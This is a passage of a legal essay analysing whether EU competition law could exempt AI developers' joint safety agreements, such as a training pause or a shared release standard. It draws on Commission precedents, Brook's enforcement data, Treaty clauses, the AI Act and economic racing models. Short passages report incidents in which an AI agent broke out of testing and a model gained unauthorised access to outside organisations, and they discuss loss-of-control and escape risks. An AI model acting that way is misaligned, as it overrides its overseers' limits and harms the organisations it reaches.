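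In 1983, the Commission exempted oil companies' participation in the International Energy Agency's system for sharing oil during a supply crisis. Brook classifies the fair distribution of oil between countries as a non-economic benefit. Most years have no such crisis, so the exemption helps answer an official who doubts that preparing for an unlikely event can be a benefit. The precedent is limited, though, because governments had set up the system and an oil crisis had occurred ten years earlier.

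The Commission also had a price for each tonne of pollution. Its estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide ranged from €41 to €61, so the highest was only about one and a half times the lowest. A small reduction in catastrophic AI risk has no accepted price, mainly because experts disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe by far more than a factor of one and a half, and any valuation has to multiply by that probability. Putting a value on human life is a smaller obstacle, since governments routinely value the prevention of deaths when they plan roads.

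Washing-machine buyers in *CECED* recovered the higher purchase price through lower electricity bills. Customers under the release standard have to wait for the product, and its greater reliability is the only benefit they get that people who don't use AI do not. *CECED* is therefore a weaker precedent the more the developers rely on reduced catastrophic risk rather than ordinary reliability.

Washing machines in classes A to C were already in the shops, and the technology was available to every manufacturer, so consumers could still buy a machine under the agreement. But when a new AI model fails its test, developers may have nothing equally capable to sell in its place. The energy classes also came from an EU directive, whereas the developers would write their own test. They could reduce this problem by adopting a test designed by a public institute.

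In other respects the comparison helps the developers. The Commission acknowledged that reducing emissions at the power station would be more effective, but it still counted the manufacturers' reduction. An official should therefore not dismiss a safety agreement merely because legislation would work better. The Commission also decided that an information campaign could not replace the ban, because buyers do not take account of costs that fall on others. The same argument applies to publishing safety test results and leaving customers to choose. A voluntary target for the industry's average would also have been inadequate, since powerful retailers could have kept ordering the less efficient machines.

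*CECED* gives the training pause much less support. The Commission noted that the agreement did not directly reduce output, because manufacturers would replace each inefficient machine with a better one, whereas developers would replace nothing during a pause.

### Jobs in *Ford/Volkswagen*, and other supporting benefits

In most of the other exemptions that mention a public benefit, the Commission justified its decision on different grounds and used the benefit only as support. The clearest example is its 1992 *Ford/Volkswagen* decision, which concerned the two carmakers' plan to develop a people carrier together and build it at a new plant in Portugal. According to *The Disappearance of Article 101(3) in the Realm of Regulation 1/2003* (Brook, 2016), the Commission considered the jobs the plant would create and its contribution to reducing regional inequality. It wrote that these benefits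 would not be enough for an exemption unless the agreement met the usual conditions, but were "an element which the Commission has taken into account".

Matra Hachette, a French competitor, challenged the exemption and lost. The Court of First Instance held in *Matra Hachette* that the Commission had been right to consider these public interests and that they had not been the basis for the exemption. Brook criticises the judgment for leaving open what would have happened if they had been. It is unclear what role a factor plays when it is taken into account but is neither necessary nor sufficient. It might tip the balance in a close case, or it might affect only how the decision is presented.

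The developers can still rely on the court's holding in *Matra Hachette* that any anticompetitive practice can in principle be exempted, however serious its effects, if it meets all the conditions. A training pause could therefore be exempted, but the holding does not show that it meets those conditions.

The Commission also exempted an agreement whose effects were closer to those of an AI pause. In *Synthetic Fibres* (1984), manufacturers coordinated plant closures, and the Commission observed that coordination would make it easier to retrain workers and find them new jobs. But Brook places this among the cases where the social benefit only reinforced other grounds for exemption. The closures also responded to overcapacity in the industry, whereas AI developers would be idling equipment for which they have plenty of customers.

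Brook lists two 1994 decisions among the exemptions that environmental and industrial policy helped to justify: *Exxon/Shell*, in which the Commission exempted an agreement between the two oil companies, and *Philips-Osram*. Such decisions show that the Commission was willing to consider the environment well before *CECED*, but it did not say until *CECED* what would follow if the environmental benefit were the only one.

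### A block exemption for shipping cartels

The EU has tolerated much more serious restrictions when exempting whole categories of agreements by regulation. In 1986 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a regulation that let shipping companies jointly fix their rates and conditions of carriage and divide markets among themselves. It justified this by "the distinctive characteristics of maritime transport". Brook thinks companies would be unlikely to get an individual exemption for agreements like these. The Council repealed the regulation in 2006.

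Block exemptions rest on the same Article 101(3) as individual ones, so the shipping regulation counts against the claim that the article has only ever been about efficiency. It is less useful as a precedent for companies that assess their own agreements, because AI developers cannot give themselves the kind of authority behind the regulation. Governments negotiated it over a long period, with the industry and other interested groups taking part, and could answer politically for the result.

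They could ask for a block exemption of their own. The Commission normally needs the Council's permission to adopt one for a new category of agreements. The Council has already given permission for agreements on standards, and that permission might cover the release standard, but a training pause would almost certainly need new permission. A block exemption must also follow the CJEU's interpretation of the four conditions, so the Commission would still have to address what counts as a benefit.

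### How often the Commission accepted public benefits

Lawyers return to the same few decisions because there are few others. Brook collected the published public enforcement proceedings under Article 101 by the Commission and the EU courts from 1958 to 2017, and by the competition authorities of France, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom from May 2004 to 2017. For each case that mentioned Article 101(3), she recorded which kinds of benefit the companies claimed and which the authority accepted. In *Priority Setting as A Double-Edged Sword*, Brook (2020) counted 1,699 actions by the six authorities in the sample, 736 of them by the Commission.

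She separates direct economic benefits, such as lower prices or better products for the people who use them, from non-economic benefits that are not directly related to the product's characteristics. Culture, financial stability and environmental gains that customers do not directly value all belong in the non-economic group. A lower chance of an AI catastrophe would mostly belong there too. For the Commission, Brook found:

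| Period | Proceedings in which the Commission applied the exemption | Direct economic benefits accepted | Non-economic benefits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1977 | 33 | 42 | 0 |
| 1978–1987 | 39 | 46 | 2 |
| 1988–April 2004 | 90 | 87 | 10 |
| May 2004–2017 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns count benefits, and one case can contain several. Over the whole period, the Commission accepted a non-economic benefit only 12 times. All 12 came after the CJEU's 1977 *Metro* judgment, which Brook credits with making this possible.

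However, Brook found only 30 instances before May 2004 in which companies relied on a non-economic benefit, so the Commission accepted such benefits about 40% as often as companies claimed them. In her 2016 paper, she calculated that the Commission granted 48% of all requests for an exemption during those years. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because one counts benefits and the other counts proceedings, but they give no sign that a non-economic argument was bound to fail. The 12 instances also leave out cases like *Ford/Volkswagen*, where a public benefit was only a supporting consideration.

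### What changed after 2004

The Commission accepted no individual defence under Article 101(3) between May 2004 and 2017. Companies also relied on the exemption less. Brook found that it came up in 22% of the Commission's proceedings, down from 60%. After the reform, no company in her sample raised a clearly non-economic benefit before the Commission.

Once companies no longer had to notify their agreements, the Commission chose its own cases, and it mostly chose serious cartels, which were never likely to qualify for exemption. These cases therefore don't prove that the narrow reading had won, and we can infer little from them about how the Commission would treat a well-designed safety standard.

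Brook argues that public policy still influences enforcement, but now through decisions about which cases to bring. The Commission told the OECD that if it found that an agreement qualified for the exemption, it would not open a case, or would close one it had already opened. Brook objects that authorities do not have to give reasons for not bringing a case. They can therefore tolerate an agreement that fails the four conditions, and other companies learn nothing from the decision.

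National authorities differed on which benefits they would consider. In Brook's sample, the British and Hungarian authorities accepted only direct economic benefits, and the British one refused to consider better working conditions for fashion models. The Dutch authority was the most open to wider benefits. It considered public health, animal welfare and the environment when it assessed a plan to stop selling chickens that did not meet minimum standards, and it considered pollution when energy companies wanted to close coal plants together. In both cases it found that the benefits did not outweigh the harm to competition. The coal case is a bad sign for a training pause, since it also involved competitors agreeing to shut down productive equipment for the public good.

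Across the five countries, the authorities found that the exemption applied in 19 proceedings, and Brook did not classify any of the accepted benefits as clearly non-economic. A few were ambiguous, such as preventing overfishing, for which a Dutch opinion allowed shrimp fishers to limit their catch. The case most obviously connected to security is from 2017, when the German authority decided not to act against a consortium that was to build small warships called corvettes for the armed forces. It found that the arrangement met the requirements of the exemption but kept its full reasoning confidential because of the military subject, so a developer cannot tell whether national security counted as a benefit.

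The Commission also tried to keep national authorities close to its own view. When the Dutch government proposed a rule that would have counted long-term benefits to society as a whole, the Commission objected that Article 101(3) covered only direct benefits, and the government dropped the proposal. The Dutch authority then announced in December 2016 that it would not take action against sustainability agreements with broad support from government, citizens and businesses. In its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which postdate Brook's data, the Commission took a more generous view of collective benefits.

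AI developers whose release standard had public support might well get the same treatment, with no approval and no investigation. That would help them, but a subscriber could still sue them for damages in a national court, where the judge would have to decide whether the standard met all four conditions of Article 101(3).

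## Whether the Treaty's policy clauses reach AI safety

Supporters of the broad reading can also rely on the Treaty's integration clauses, which require the EU to consider certain goals, such as environmental protection, in all its policies, including competition policy. If one of these clauses covered AI safety, developers could argue that authorities must take a lower risk of catastrophe into account when they apply Article 101(3). None of the clauses mentions AI or technological safety, so developers would have to fit their claim into a clause written for another purpose.

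### The wording and position of the clauses

An integration clause does not create a separate policy. It affects how the EU carries out the policies it already has. When the EU sets fishing quotas, for example, Article 11 TFEU requires it to consider the environment as well as the fishing industry. The relevant articles differ in strength:

| Article | Goal | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Consistency between EU policies | "shall ensure" |
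| 9 | Human health, along with employment, education and social protection | "shall take into account" |
| 11 | Environmental protection | "must be integrated" |
| 12 | Consumer protection | "shall be taken into account" |
| 168(1) | Human health | "shall be ensured" |
| 169(1) | Consumers' health, safety and economic interests | "shall contribute to" |

*Agreements That Mitigate Climate Change and the Prohibition of Anticompetitive Agreements* points out that only Article 11 uses "must be integrated", and treats this stronger wording as deliberate. But Article 168(1) is not obviously weaker, because it requires the EU to ensure a high level of health protection, not merely to consider it. Article 169(1) is hardly an integration clause, since it describes what the EU's own consumer policy should do.

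Article 7 requires the EU to take all its objectives into account but adds none of its own. Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union lists those objectives, including peace, security and the protection of citizens in the EU's dealings with the wider world, which might help developers. The list also includes scientific and technological advance, which an opponent of the training pause would cite. The CJEU has held that this list does not by itself give individuals any rights, so a developer could not win a case on it alone.

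A clause's position in the Treaty also matters. In *European Superleague Company* (2023), the CJEU held that authorities need not take the aims of Article 165 TFEU, which concerns sport, into account "in a binding manner" when they apply the competition rules. It reasoned that the EU can only support the member states' own action on sport, and that Article 165 is not among the "provisions having general application" in Part One of the Treaty. The court listed environmental and consumer protection among the subjects of those provisions.

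The thesis on climate agreements infers that Article 11, which is in Part One, binds authorities when they interpret Article 101, and says the court made Article 11's general application "abundantly clear". The inference is reasonable, but the court was explaining what Article 165 does not do and had not been asked about the environment.

Health is a harder case, because Article 168 is in the same part of the Treaty as Article 165 on sport, and the EU's powers over health are also mostly supporting. Developers could reply that Article 168(1), unlike Article 165, expressly applies to all EU policies. They could add that Article 9, in Part One, also covers health, though it only requires the EU to take health protection into account.

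### How Article 11 supports counting environmental benefits

When the Commission decides whether an agreement qualifies for the exemption, it is implementing an EU policy, so Article 11 applies. The first condition of Article 101(3) refers to technical and economic "progress", which can reasonably include cleaner production. The argument is that if one interpretation of "progress" lets the Commission consider the environment and another doesn't, Article 11 requires the Commission to choose the first.

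The CJEU has reasoned this way in other fields, when the integration clause had a different number. In *PreussenElektra* (2001), it cited the clause in allowing Germany to make electricity suppliers buy local renewable power at minimum prices, although this could hinder imports. *Concordia Bus Finland* (2002) is closer to the developers' problem. Helsinki had invited bids for a bus contract and gave extra points for low emissions and noise. EU procurement law allowed it to choose the "economically most advantageous" bid. The CJEU relied partly on the integration clause in holding that the city's criteria did not have to be purely economic.

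*Concordia* is useful to developers because the court used the clause to read "economically" more broadly. But the court also required the criteria to be linked to the subject of the contract, and the emissions came from the buses the city was paying for. The release standard has a similar link because it tests how dangerous the developers' own models are, but a promise to spend some of their profits on pandemic research would not have one.

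In the most important recent case, C-594/18 P (2020), the CJEU ruled on state aid for the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in England. The UK had offered the operator a stable price for its electricity, compensation if politicians closed the plant early, and a guarantee on its debts. The Commission approved the aid under Article 107(3)(c) TFEU, which allows aid that develops an economic activity without harming trading conditions too much. Austria, which opposes nuclear power, asked the EU courts to annul the approval.

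Austria lost, but the CJEU rejected the lower court's view that the Euratom Treaty, which governs nuclear energy in the EU, kept the EU's environmental rules out of the case. It held that both those rules and Article 11 apply to nuclear energy. If the subsidised activity breaches the environmental rules, the Commission must refuse the aid without further examination. Environmental rules could therefore decide a state aid case even though Article 107(3)(c) does not mention the environment.

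In *The Hinkley Point C ruling* (2021), the environmental law charity ClientEarth went further, arguing that the Commission must apply the EU's climate goals to every grant of state aid and refuse aid to activities that undermine them. It relied partly on the duty of consistency in Article 7. If the same duty applied to agreements between companies, competition officials would have to give real weight to EU goals outside competition law. But that is a large step from the judgment, which dealt with activities that break the law, not those that merely fit a policy badly.

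### Why a clause cannot add a fifth condition

Opponents argue that an integration clause can guide the interpretation of the four conditions but cannot add another ground for exemption, and they can cite *Hinkley Point* too. In *The Court of Justice confirms the Commission decision approving United Kingdom aid* (2020), its press release on the case, the CJEU explained that the Commission must first check that the plant would not break environmental law. The Commission then need only weigh the aid's harm to competition and trade, and can leave any other environmental harm out of the balance. According to Lexxion's *The Compatibility of State Aid with the Internal Market*, the lower court had likewise described the exercise as weighing the aid's advantages against its harm to the internal market.

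Environmental protection therefore limited what the Commission could approve in *Hinkley Point*. AI developers, by contrast, want to use safety to justify an agreement that would otherwise be unlawful. An agreement to hide serious incidents from regulators would be a closer parallel to the judgment. An authority should reject such an agreement because it breaches the AI Act, whatever its benefits.

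Still, the result depended heavily on the text. Austria lost on a condition about "trading conditions", and pollution is not a trading condition. "Progress", the word in Article 101(3), is much broader. The CJEU also refused to require that the aid serve an objective of common interest, because Article 107(3)(c) contains no such requirement. A court that read Article 101(3) as literally would not require progress to take the form of an efficiency.

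A policy clause can probably settle the meaning of an open word in the first condition, as one did in *Concordia*, but it probably cannot excuse a failure to meet the other three. This reading is compatible with paragraph 42 of the 2004 Guidelines, under which other Treaty goals count if they fit within the four conditions. It would also leave the second condition intact, so Article 11 would not let a benefit to bystanders replace the customers' fair share.

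A policy goal can have some influence on competition law without an integration clause. Advocate General Rantos, who advised the CJEU in *European Superleague*, treated even the Treaty's article on sport as a "standard in the interpretation and application" of the competition rules, as BCLP's *Showing anti-competitiveness the red card* explains. The court did not go that far, but it acknowledged sport's social and educational importance. Developers could ask for similar recognition of AI safety but would not be entitled to it.

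### Which AI dangers the clauses cover

Engineered pandemics are the AI risk that the Treaty's policy clauses cover most easily. Article 168 makes combating serious cross-border threats to health one of the EU's tasks, and a 2022 regulation on such threats covers those of biological, chemical, environmental and unknown origin. There seems to be little reason to exclude a virus designed with the help of an AI model when a natural one would count.

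The case law on health also supports action against uncertain risks. In March 1996, the Commission banned exports of British beef after scientists suggested that mad cow disease might cause a fatal brain disease in people. The UK challenged the ban, but the CJEU upheld it in 1998, holding that the EU institutions may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk to health are fully apparent. The Court found support in the Treaty's environmental article, which listed human health among its aims and at that time contained the integration clause. Developers could cite this judgment to argue that the stronger wording of Article 11 covers health.

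However, the court was deciding when a public authority may take precautions. Even under the precautionary principle, companies that claim the exemption have to prove that they meet its conditions. The principle may make an official more willing to accept a cautious estimate in place of a precise one.

The health clauses do not fit cyberattacks well. If an AI agent shut down a power grid, hospital patients might die, but protecting power grids is not health policy in the ordinary sense. If a developer argued that anything that kills people is a health matter, a court would probably find the argument too broad, as it would the widest reading of *Metro*.

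Consumer protection covers a model that harms the person using it, for example by emptying their bank account. In EU consumer law, a consumer is normally a private individual who buys something for purposes outside their trade or profession. Article 12 would therefore leave out most business customers, whom Article 101(3) protects, as well as everybody who never uses AI. Article 12 may even hurt the developers' case, because Article 169(1) also protects consumers' economic interests, including those of subscribers like the plaintiffs in *Buist*.

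Article 11 itself would cover an ecological catastrophe, such as a crop disease designed with AI or the sabotage of a chemical plant. Developers who agreed to pause training could also claim a more ordinary environmental benefit, because training large models uses a lot of electricity. An official should be sceptical of this claim, because the saving comes merely from producing less, and steelmakers who agreed to cut their output could also claim to be reducing emissions.

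None of the clauses covers loss of human control over AI as such. If an AI system escaped human control and released a pathogen, the health clauses would cover the pandemic but not the escape. If people gradually lost the ability to correct or shut down the systems that ran their economy, without anyone dying as a result, no clause would obviously apply. This gap is serious because loss of control is one of the main dangers Amodei gave as a reason for slowing down.

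### The rights to life and health

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has the same legal value as the Treaties and could fill part of this gap. Article 2 of the Charter protects the right to life whatever the threat, including a pandemic, a cyberattack or an AI system that nobody can stop. Article 35, on health care, largely repeats the integration clause in Article 168(1) TFEU, so it adds little.

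The Charter binds the EU institutions, and it binds member states when they implement EU law, so the Commission and national courts must respect it when they apply Article 101. The right to life can require a state to protect people from dangers that others create. After a methane explosion at a rubbish tip near Istanbul killed 39 people living nearby, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) that Turkey had violated the right to life because the authorities knew about the danger and did not do enough. The Charter gives the right at least the same meaning as the European Convention on Human Rights does. Developers could argue that training the most advanced AI models is now a dangerous activity too.

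But this duty falls on the state, which can fulfil it through legislation and inspections, so the state does not necessarily have to allow companies to restrict competition. A competition authority that prohibited a training pause could reply that other officials have the power to take a dangerous model off the market. Under Article 51, the Charter also creates no new powers or tasks for the EU. Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business, which a smaller rival might invoke against a standard written by larger companies.

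The Charter is more useful as an aid to interpretation. If "progress" has two plausible meanings, a court should hesitate to choose the one that excludes saving lives. This argument rests on the right to life, so it does not extend to a loss of control that kills nobody.

### The AI Act's purpose and its definition of systemic risk

The EU legislature addressed these dangers more directly in the AI Act. Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market, promote the use of trustworthy AI and support innovation, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and environmental protection. Safety is one of several purposes, and Article 1 does not rank them.

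DLA Piper's *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026) quotes the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The risk must be:

1. specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models;
2. significant in its impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
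3. capable of spreading at scale across the value chain.

The second element helps developers because the legislature treated mass harm to health or security as a cause of "significant impact on the Union market", which is close to what developers have to argue under the narrow reading. An official could answer that the phrase reflects the Act's legal basis, which is mainly the EU's power to regulate the internal market. The definition also covers much more than catastrophes. DLA Piper suggests that a large-scale breach of competition law through AI might itself be a systemic risk, although it accepts that the point is unsettled.

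Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to test models for these risks, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to secure both the models and the computers that hold them. A recital in the Act mentions weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and failures to keep a model aligned with human intent. The Act is therefore better evidence than any integration clause that the EU regards loss of control as a public danger.

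### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that tells developers in more detail how to meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter's lead experts assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, which is roughly the kind of group that would join the sample agreements.

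The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which can happen without any deaths.

The chapter also encourages cooperation. Signatories recognise "the advantages of collaborative efficiency", for example through sharing evaluation methods or infrastructure. They may agree to share information about systemic risks if they protect sensitive information and comply with "applicable Union law". This includes competition law, although the chapter does not name it, so the Code gives no exemption from Article 101. Developers who enter the testing agreement can still point out that a Commission-endorsed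 text describes pooled testing as efficient.

They can also argue that the Code is easier to follow if rivals cooperate. When a company assesses its model, it must consider serious incidents and near misses involving similar models. It could learn about some of these from the press, but a rival's account of what went wrong would be much more useful. The Code requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, but doesn't require them to tell each other.

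The joint forecasting that the Code allows carries more risk under competition law. Each signatory must estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk category than any it has already built, and may use "aggregate forecasts" made with other providers. The date a rival expects to reach a new level of capability may be close to its next launch date. With only a few companies taking part, each could remove its own estimate from an average and learn a good deal about the others.

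The commitment on whether to proceed is the most relevant one for the release standard and the training pause. Each signatory promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them first and, if necessary, keep the model off the market or recall it. Developers can use this as evidence that EU policy accepts delay for the sake of safety. But since each company has already promised to hold back a model that it considers too dangerous, their agreement would mainly add a common limit, whereas under the Code each company sets and justifies its own.

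The Code may also help developers present their evidence. It calls for estimates of the probability and severity of each systemic risk, which can range from a qualitative score such as "moderate" to a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros. An official could not easily object to the form of such an estimate, but could still doubt the figures.

### Whether legislation can change the meaning of Article 101(3)

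The AI Act cannot amend Article 101(3). The European Parliament and the Council adopted the Act as ordinary legislation, but changing the Treaty requires the approval of every member state. If the two conflict, the Treaty prevails. One of the Act's recitals also leaves the prohibitions in EU competition law unaffected.

Legislation can still help a court decide what a Treaty word means. In *CILFIT* (1982), the CJEU said that a provision of EU law must be read in the light of EU law as a whole and of that law's "state of evolution" when the provision is applied. The phrase "technical or economic progress" dates from the 1957 Treaty of Rome. A court applying it to AI in 2026 can reasonably consider that the legislature now treats controlling systemic risks as part of developing the technology properly. That supports the broad reading, which requires a public interest that the EU recognises.

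However, the Act is much weaker evidence that rival companies may pursue this interest by restricting competition. When the EU has wanted to allow that, it has done so explicitly. Since December 2021, for example, rules made under a special Treaty power over agriculture have allowed farmers to make certain sustainability agreements that restrict competition, if the restrictions are indispensable to meeting standards higher than the law requires. For other industries, Article 103 TFEU allows the Council to define the scope of the competition rules, but the Council has not done so for AI safety.

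### Enforcement in late 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

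Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and a second incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The Commission was still gathering information in late November.

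Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One difficulty is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks out of a private test and attacks a real company does not clearly fall into either category.

The answer affects the exemption because developers cannot claim credit for what the Act already requires. If the Act does not cover accidents during private testing, the testing agreement could fill that gap. Weak supervision might leave another gap. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies say about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. Outside evaluators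 working under a safety agreement could do some of that checking, but the developers can claim less benefit as the AI Office does more of it itself.

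## Reasons for and against counting public safety as a benefit

The case law and the policy clauses allow both readings of the first condition, so a court may ask which would work better. Legal scholars have disagreed about this for more than twenty years, usually when discussing pollution or animal welfare. Some of their arguments are stronger when the benefit is fewer deaths, and others are weaker.

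### Whether companies and judges should weigh public goals

The main objection to the broad reading is that it lets companies make decisions that belong to governments. In a 2019 article, *Strict Competition Enforcement and Welfare*, the legal scholar Edith Loozen argued from the EU's constitutional structure that companies should compete and governments should look after public interests. A company answers to its owners and has no mandate from the public. If five AI developers agree on a six-month training pause, they decide how much delay every customer in Europe must accept for a given gain in safety, and voters cannot remove them if they get it wrong.

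Luc Peeperkorn, a former Commission competition official, made a related argument in *Competition Policy Is Not a Stopgap!* (2021). He thinks that if the law protects people too little, governments should improve it, and competition authorities should not fill the gap by tolerating agreements between rivals. A private agreement could also make the problem look solved, so that legislators turn to something else.

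Letting judges weigh public goals against competition also raises a problem of legitimacy. When the Commission proposed in 1999 to let national courts apply the exemption, it described Article 101(3) as a framework for economic assessment, not a way to set the competition rules aside for political reasons. The concern was partly practical, because if every national court could weigh public goals as it saw fit, the same agreement to pause AI training might be lawful in one member state and void in another.

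Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for competition, seems to hold a similar view. In a speech in Berlin in March 2026, of which the Commission published an extract, she said that competition enforcement can complement political priorities but that "parliaments decide on political priorities and trade-offs". Three months later she said in Brussels that competition policy must be connected to wider challenges, including resilience and technological sovereignty. The two statements are compatible if authorities may support a goal that a parliament has already chosen. Neither statement suggests that companies may choose that goal themselves.

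Christopher Townley gave the fullest answer in his 2009 book *Article 81 EC and Public Policy*. He argued that public policy goals have a place in the competition rules because the Treaty links EU policies to each other, and that authorities should balance those goals openly. On this view, an official who considers health when applying Article 101(3) is carrying out a political decision that the member states made when they ratified the Treaty. Loozen's side can reply that the member states wrote "technical or economic progress" into the exemption and could have included "public safety" too.

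A better argument for the broad reading is that an authority that ignores public safety is still making a trade-off. If it prohibits a pause and counts only the harm to customers, it in effect gives no weight to everyone else's lives. Excluding a benefit may be tolerable when it is a slight improvement in chicken welfare, but is much harder to defend when it is a lower chance of mass death.

Giorgio Monti showed in a 2002 article how the Commission used exemptions to pursue policies other than competition before the reform. Brook argues that this practice has since moved to the choice of which cases to pursue. If so, that is a concern for democratic control, because citizens can at least read and criticise a reasoned exemption.

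Judges also have relevant experience, since EU courts regularly decide whether a national health measure justifies a barrier to trade. But in those cases a government has chosen the level of protection and the court reviews its choice. With a private safety agreement, the companies choose the level, and the judge may be the first public official to consider it.

The legitimacy objection is therefore strong if a judge must decide how much risk society should accept, but considerably weaker if a public body has already identified the danger and the court only has to check whether the agreement reduces it. Developers can address the objection by writing a public institute's test into the agreement and letting the institute set the pass mark. Governments could also help. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the EU would convene AI companies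 to discuss how public authorities can help them pace frontier AI development. A published recommendation from those talks would not make an agreement lawful, but it would answer much of the complaint that the companies had appointed themselves to protect the public.

Time poses a different difficulty for Peeperkorn's argument. Amodei wrote in his September essay that passing laws can take a long time while AI advances quickly, so companies should work together in the meantime. Any industry seeking an exemption can claim that its problem is urgent, and an official should not accept the claim merely because a chief executive believes it. If the evidence is good, though, the sensible response is an exemption that ends when legislation arrives, because urgency does very little to justify a permanent agreement.

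### When cooperation produces less safety than competition

Economists have questioned whether an agreement would increase public safety at all. This objection is more awkward because it applies even if public safety counts as a benefit.

In *Can Collusion Promote Sustainable Consumption and Production?* (2017), Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Yossi Spiegel modelled firms that first decide how much to invest in sustainability and then set their prices or output. Buyers in the model will pay more for a sustainable product. If the firms coordinate their investments but still compete for customers afterwards, they invest less than they would without an agreement, and consumers are worse off. If they instead coordinate prices or output and compete on sustainability, they invest more, because winning each customer becomes more profitable. Consumers can gain from this if the products are close substitutes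 and the investment is cheap enough.

The first result follows from business stealing. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI developer can spend €50 million on a safeguard that stops its agent from deleting customers' files. The safeguard would bring in extra business worth €80 million, of which €60 million would come from the developer's only rival. The developer builds it because it would gain €30 million, and the rival builds one for the same reason.

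Now suppose they decide together. If both build the safeguard, the €60 million that each takes from the other cancels out. Each then spends €50 million to gain €20 million from new customers, so both would do better by agreeing to leave the safeguard out, even though customers want it.

In *Corporate Social Responsibility by Joint Agreement*, Schinkel and Leonard Treuren considered firms that may care about responsible behaviour for its own sake as well as for profit. They found that even these firms made less effort when they agreed directly on the level of effort.

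The Dutch chicken case supports the argument against counting public safety as a benefit. After the Dutch competition authority objected to the industry's joint plan for better animal welfare, supermarkets introduced their own standards, and in 2020 the authority reported that the chicken on sale exceeded the plan's requirements. Animal welfare campaigns and a label that shoppers could recognise helped. But if the industry had adopted a joint standard, companies might well have stopped improving once they met it.

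These results depend on buyers rewarding the company that does more. Buyers do reward some kinds of AI safety. A business will pay for an agent that doesn't leak its data, and will find out fairly quickly if the agent does. It has much less reason to pay for a lower chance that somebody else uses the model to design a pathogen, and it can't easily tell which developer has reduced that chance the most.

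But an agreement to delay release can also increase safety. Suppose a developer is considering three more months of testing. Waiting would save it €50 million in expected accident costs but lose it €200 million in profit, €180 million of which would go to a rival that doesn't wait. If it waits alone, it loses €150 million overall, so it releases the model without the extra testing. If both companies agree to wait, customers can't switch to the other, so each loses only €20 million in profit and still saves €50 million.

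In both examples, the companies' incentives depend on how one company's extra safety affects its rivals' profits. If the extra safety takes customers from rivals, the companies have a joint interest in providing less of it. If it sends customers to rivals, each company acting alone provides too little, and an agreement can help. The developers' race to the bottom is the second situation, so Schinkel's models do not refute it, but they do show that a developer cannot simply assert it. For each measure in the agreement, an authority should ask whether a company that adopted the measure alone would win or lose customers.

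The narrow reading largely leaves out safety that protects people other than the customer, which is where an agreement could add the most. Safety that protects the customer is easiest to present as an efficiency gain, but competition already supplies much of it and an agreement may reduce it. An authority that counts only customer safety may end up approving agreements that do little good and rejecting useful ones.

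However, an agreement between profit-seeking companies does not make them take harm to other people into account. In the second example, they wait because an accident would cost each of them €50 million. If nearly all the harm fell on other people and an accident cost each developer only €10 million, they would not agree to wait three months, whatever the danger to the public. They might instead agree on a shorter, cheaper delay and describe it as prudent. The agreement removes the fear of being overtaken, but the companies still choose the level of safety that suits them. An authority therefore has good reason to care more about who sets the pass mark than about whether there is one.

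*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, largely supports the race argument. It models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of skill and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how many precautions it skipped. Disaster can become more likely if there are more teams, or if each team would hate more to see another win.

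Surprisingly, the danger also increases the more the teams know about each other's capabilities, since a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. The model is very simple. It has only one winner and one release, whereas real developers release new AI models every few months and can learn from each other's accidents. But its result is a safety reason, as well as a legal one, for the testing agreement to keep incident reports free of clues about how advanced an unreleased AI model is.

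### Whether competition itself lowers AI risk

Ribera discussed AI at Fordham University's competition law conference in New York on 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei's essay appeared. The European Commission published an extract of her speech, "Building a democratic, competitive and sustainable future for artificial intelligence". In it, she called antitrust enforcement the "first line of defence" in keeping markets open, but said it could come too late in digital markets, which is why the EU has the Digital Markets Act, a law that sets rules for the largest platforms in advance. She said a key aim of her enforcement had been to stop big technology companies from using their past dominance to gain control of AI.

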